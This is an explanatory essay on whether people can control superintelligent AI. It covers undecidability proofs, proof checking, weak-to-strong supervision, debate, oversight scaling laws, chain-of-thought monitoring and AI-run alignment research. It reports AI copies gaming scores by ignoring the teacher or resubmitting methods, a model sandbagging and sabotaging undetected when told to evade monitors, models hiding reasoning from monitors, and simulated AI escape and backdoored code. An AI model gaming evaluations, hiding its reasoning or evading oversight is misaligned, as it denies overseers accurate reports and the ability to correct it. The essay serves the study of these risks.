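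A capable AI can acquire power that nobody meant to give it. Restrictions on its access depend on software, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. An AI could also earn money or persuade people to help it. Owners may give it access because doing so is profitable, and dkalish expects profit and the rivalry between the United States and China to speed up the adoption of AI.

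Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for AIs that can't break through the restrictions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, reports that they say their account of how people and AI would divide the work doesn't apply to superintelligent AI, which they consider incoherent as usually described. This leaves open what would happen if someone built a system that fitted the description anyway.

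### No checker for every program

Some writers claim that mathematics has already ruled out control. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. The proof uses Turing's result that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will stop.

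A perfect harm checker can't exist, because it could be used to determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T stops, so the checker's answer about the new program would reveal whether T stops.

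The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the program is. By the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file, yet people use computers safely enough. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that we run billions of programs without a guarantee that they are safe. They doubt that superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense, but say computability theory can't answer that question.

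The theorem also doesn't cover a checker that may refuse to approve a program. If it approves only programs it can prove harmless, it will reject some harmless ones but never let a harmful one through. Developers can design a program to make the proof easy. For example, a program with a timer that ends it after a million steps is certain to stop.

Engineers already prove such things about restricted programs, for instance in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think these methods can't help with a superintelligence because it would have to run any kind of program and respond to the whole state of the world. The theorem doesn't establish this judgement about what a useful AI needs.

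Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, "busy beavers", shows how much people can prove about particular programs. Busy beavers are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No procedure can identify them in general, and when they wrote, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

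In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes part of the mathematics. Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem, a general result about which properties of programs no procedure can decide. Fox finds that the theorem can't in general be used to settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. He adds that proofs may be possible for certain designs and requirements, such as being able to switch a system off.

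A proof of safety for a general-purpose AI is still far off because it would need three things nobody has: an exact definition of harm, an accurate model of the world, and a way to reason about billions of learned parameters. On the first, Fox notes that people struggle to state their wishes precisely enough for a machine.

### A proof is easier to check than to find

If people can check an AI's work before using it, they don't have to predict everything the AI will do. Checking work is often much easier than producing it. Finding values that satisfy a large 3-SAT puzzle can take longer than the age of the universe, but checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list of conditions.

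Mathematical proofs are the best example of work that is easier to check than to produce. Many of the manuscripts that AI produced in 2026 came with proofs in Lean, as did the two claimed disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis. The core of Lean's checker is a fairly small program, and an ordinary computer can run it on a proof that took an enormous data centre to find. The check works the same way whether the author was a student or a machine a billion times more capable, and whether or not the author was honest.

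People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they think it means. A small mistake in a definition could turn a famous problem into an easy one, and Lean would still accept the proof. This is one reason an independent review is useful even after a proof has passed. Checking the statement is much less work than following the proof, since a statement may fill a page and its proof thousands of pages.

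Most work can't be checked the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. In chess, anyone can check that a move is legal, but a beginner can't tell whether a sacrifice will lead to an advantage thirty moves later. A plan to reform a country's pensions is even harder to judge, because every step can look reasonable even if the whole plan is bad, people disagree about what counts as success, and the results take decades to arrive.

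Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear standards, such as proofs, "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. They worry about the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, and think deciding whether a new AI is safe is one of them. Researchers can't test an AI's safety by releasing it and seeing whether it causes a disaster, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty.

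Combining that evidence is difficult too. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they all miss the AI when it is wrong, that chance is at least 10%. AIs that do this research are especially likely to make the same mistakes if they had the same training. Training also rewards them for work that human reviewers approve, so even if no AI deceives anyone on purpose, the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers can't see.

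### Weak teachers and strong students

Scalable oversight is the study of how weaker judges can supervise more capable systems. Since nobody has a superintelligence to test, researchers often have a small model stand in for people and a larger one for the superintelligence.

In 2023 a team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, which made many mistakes. A method that encouraged GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. A stronger model can surpass the weaker model that supplies its training answers because it has already learned much of what those answers are meant to teach.

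Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student could score 90% if it learned from correct answers. If the student scores 75% after learning from the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a student model using a weaker teacher model. The student, which had about eight times as many parameters as the teacher, learned to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the teacher's performance and that of a student trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and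 recovered 23% of this gap. The Claude copies recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, while their second-best worked on mathematics but made results on code worse.

The 97% is probably too favourable. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same experiment, that the AIs could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which makes it easier to find methods that happen to suit one test. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Some copies also cheated. On mathematics, one ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer, which was usually correct. Anthropic caught and disqualified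 these entries, which it could do because people still understood the methods. It warns that later AIs might produce an "alien science" that people can't verify.

### Judging a debate

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers before a weaker judge. Proponents hope that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one, which would let the judge reach a right answer they couldn't find alone. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people judged answers to questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate between AIs that had read the story. The judges could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine, a check that many real disputes don't allow.

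Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate would settle whether a new AI is safe. A debate might narrow the dispute to whether one experiment is relevant, but someone would still have to judge that, and experts may disagree. Debates also don't solve the problem of combining evidence whose errors are linked.

### Twenty small steps

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an opponent tries to defeat an overseer. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role and compared these with its general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They fitted lines to these ratings and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against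 an opponent rated 400 points higher than the overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge could win half of all debates by guessing, so even the best of these results is barely above chance. The estimates fall further as the gap widens. But the games are simple, and the models are now old and were told to play a role. The most useful finding is that extra intelligence helps the two sides by different amounts, depending on the game. In debate, better judges did better, while stronger debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers gained far more than stronger overseers, mainly because more of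 their altered programs worked.

The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which people trust a weak AI to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. Whether a chain helps depends on how much advantage the game gives the overseer when both sides are equally capable. The next table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a gap of 3,600 Elo points, a billion-fold difference in playing strength, and assumes that the overseer's advantage stays the same at every level.

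| Overseer's odds against an equally capable AI | Chance of success in one step | Chance in twenty equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 430 billion |
| 10 to 1 | 1 in 100 million | 0.7% |
| 100 to 1 | 1 in 10 million | 57% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1 in 1 million | 95% |

Overseeing such a system directly is hopeless in every row of the table, but a chain of overseers could work if checking were much easier than cheating. A vast gap therefore matters less if capability grows in small steps and each new AI can be tested against a trusted one close to its own level. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but one corrupted overseer could approve a whole series of bad successors. In a game like Backdoor Code, the overseer's advantage would also shrink as both sides improved.

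Engels and colleagues also work out how the risk builds up. If oversight succeeds for 99% of new generations and a new one arrives every month, the chance that it has never failed falls to 50% in less than six years.

### Reading the reasoning

Before answering a hard question, a current model usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, which developers can read for signs of bad intentions. The games leave out this advantage for overseers. The essay in Persuasion says that users can also inspect a chatbot's reasoning by clicking on its "thinking" label. But the text may omit some of what influenced the answer. A 2025 paper whose authors included OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

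The evidence still looked good early in 2026. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports an OpenAI study of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The models mostly failed to follow simple instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can't control its written reasoning would struggle to hide a plan in it.

That changed within six months. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. OpenAI says Astra is also less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

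OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But if the monitors relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could mean that misbehaviour has become harder to detect rather than less common.

Part of the reason may be Astra's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers several times, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. The experts Fortune quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide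 standard. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that reading the chain of thought will very probably stop serving its present purpose within a year. OpenAI says that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning.

### AI that trains its successor

People could also use AI to find and correct the faults of other AIs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Claude proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and built on the ones that worked. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test that Claude had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

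Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced human researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The AIs beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AIs, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance.

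In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours helping to train a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a test of behaviour to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. This is one link, between models of nearly equal ability, in the kind of chain that Engels and colleagues describe. But the early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 was working towards the same kind of test used to measure its success.

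All of this work had a score to aim for, so it doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues' concern about faults that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues accept that limit and add that the more serious faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so a trial that now takes half an hour could take a week. That would be another reason for safety research to fall behind capabilities research.
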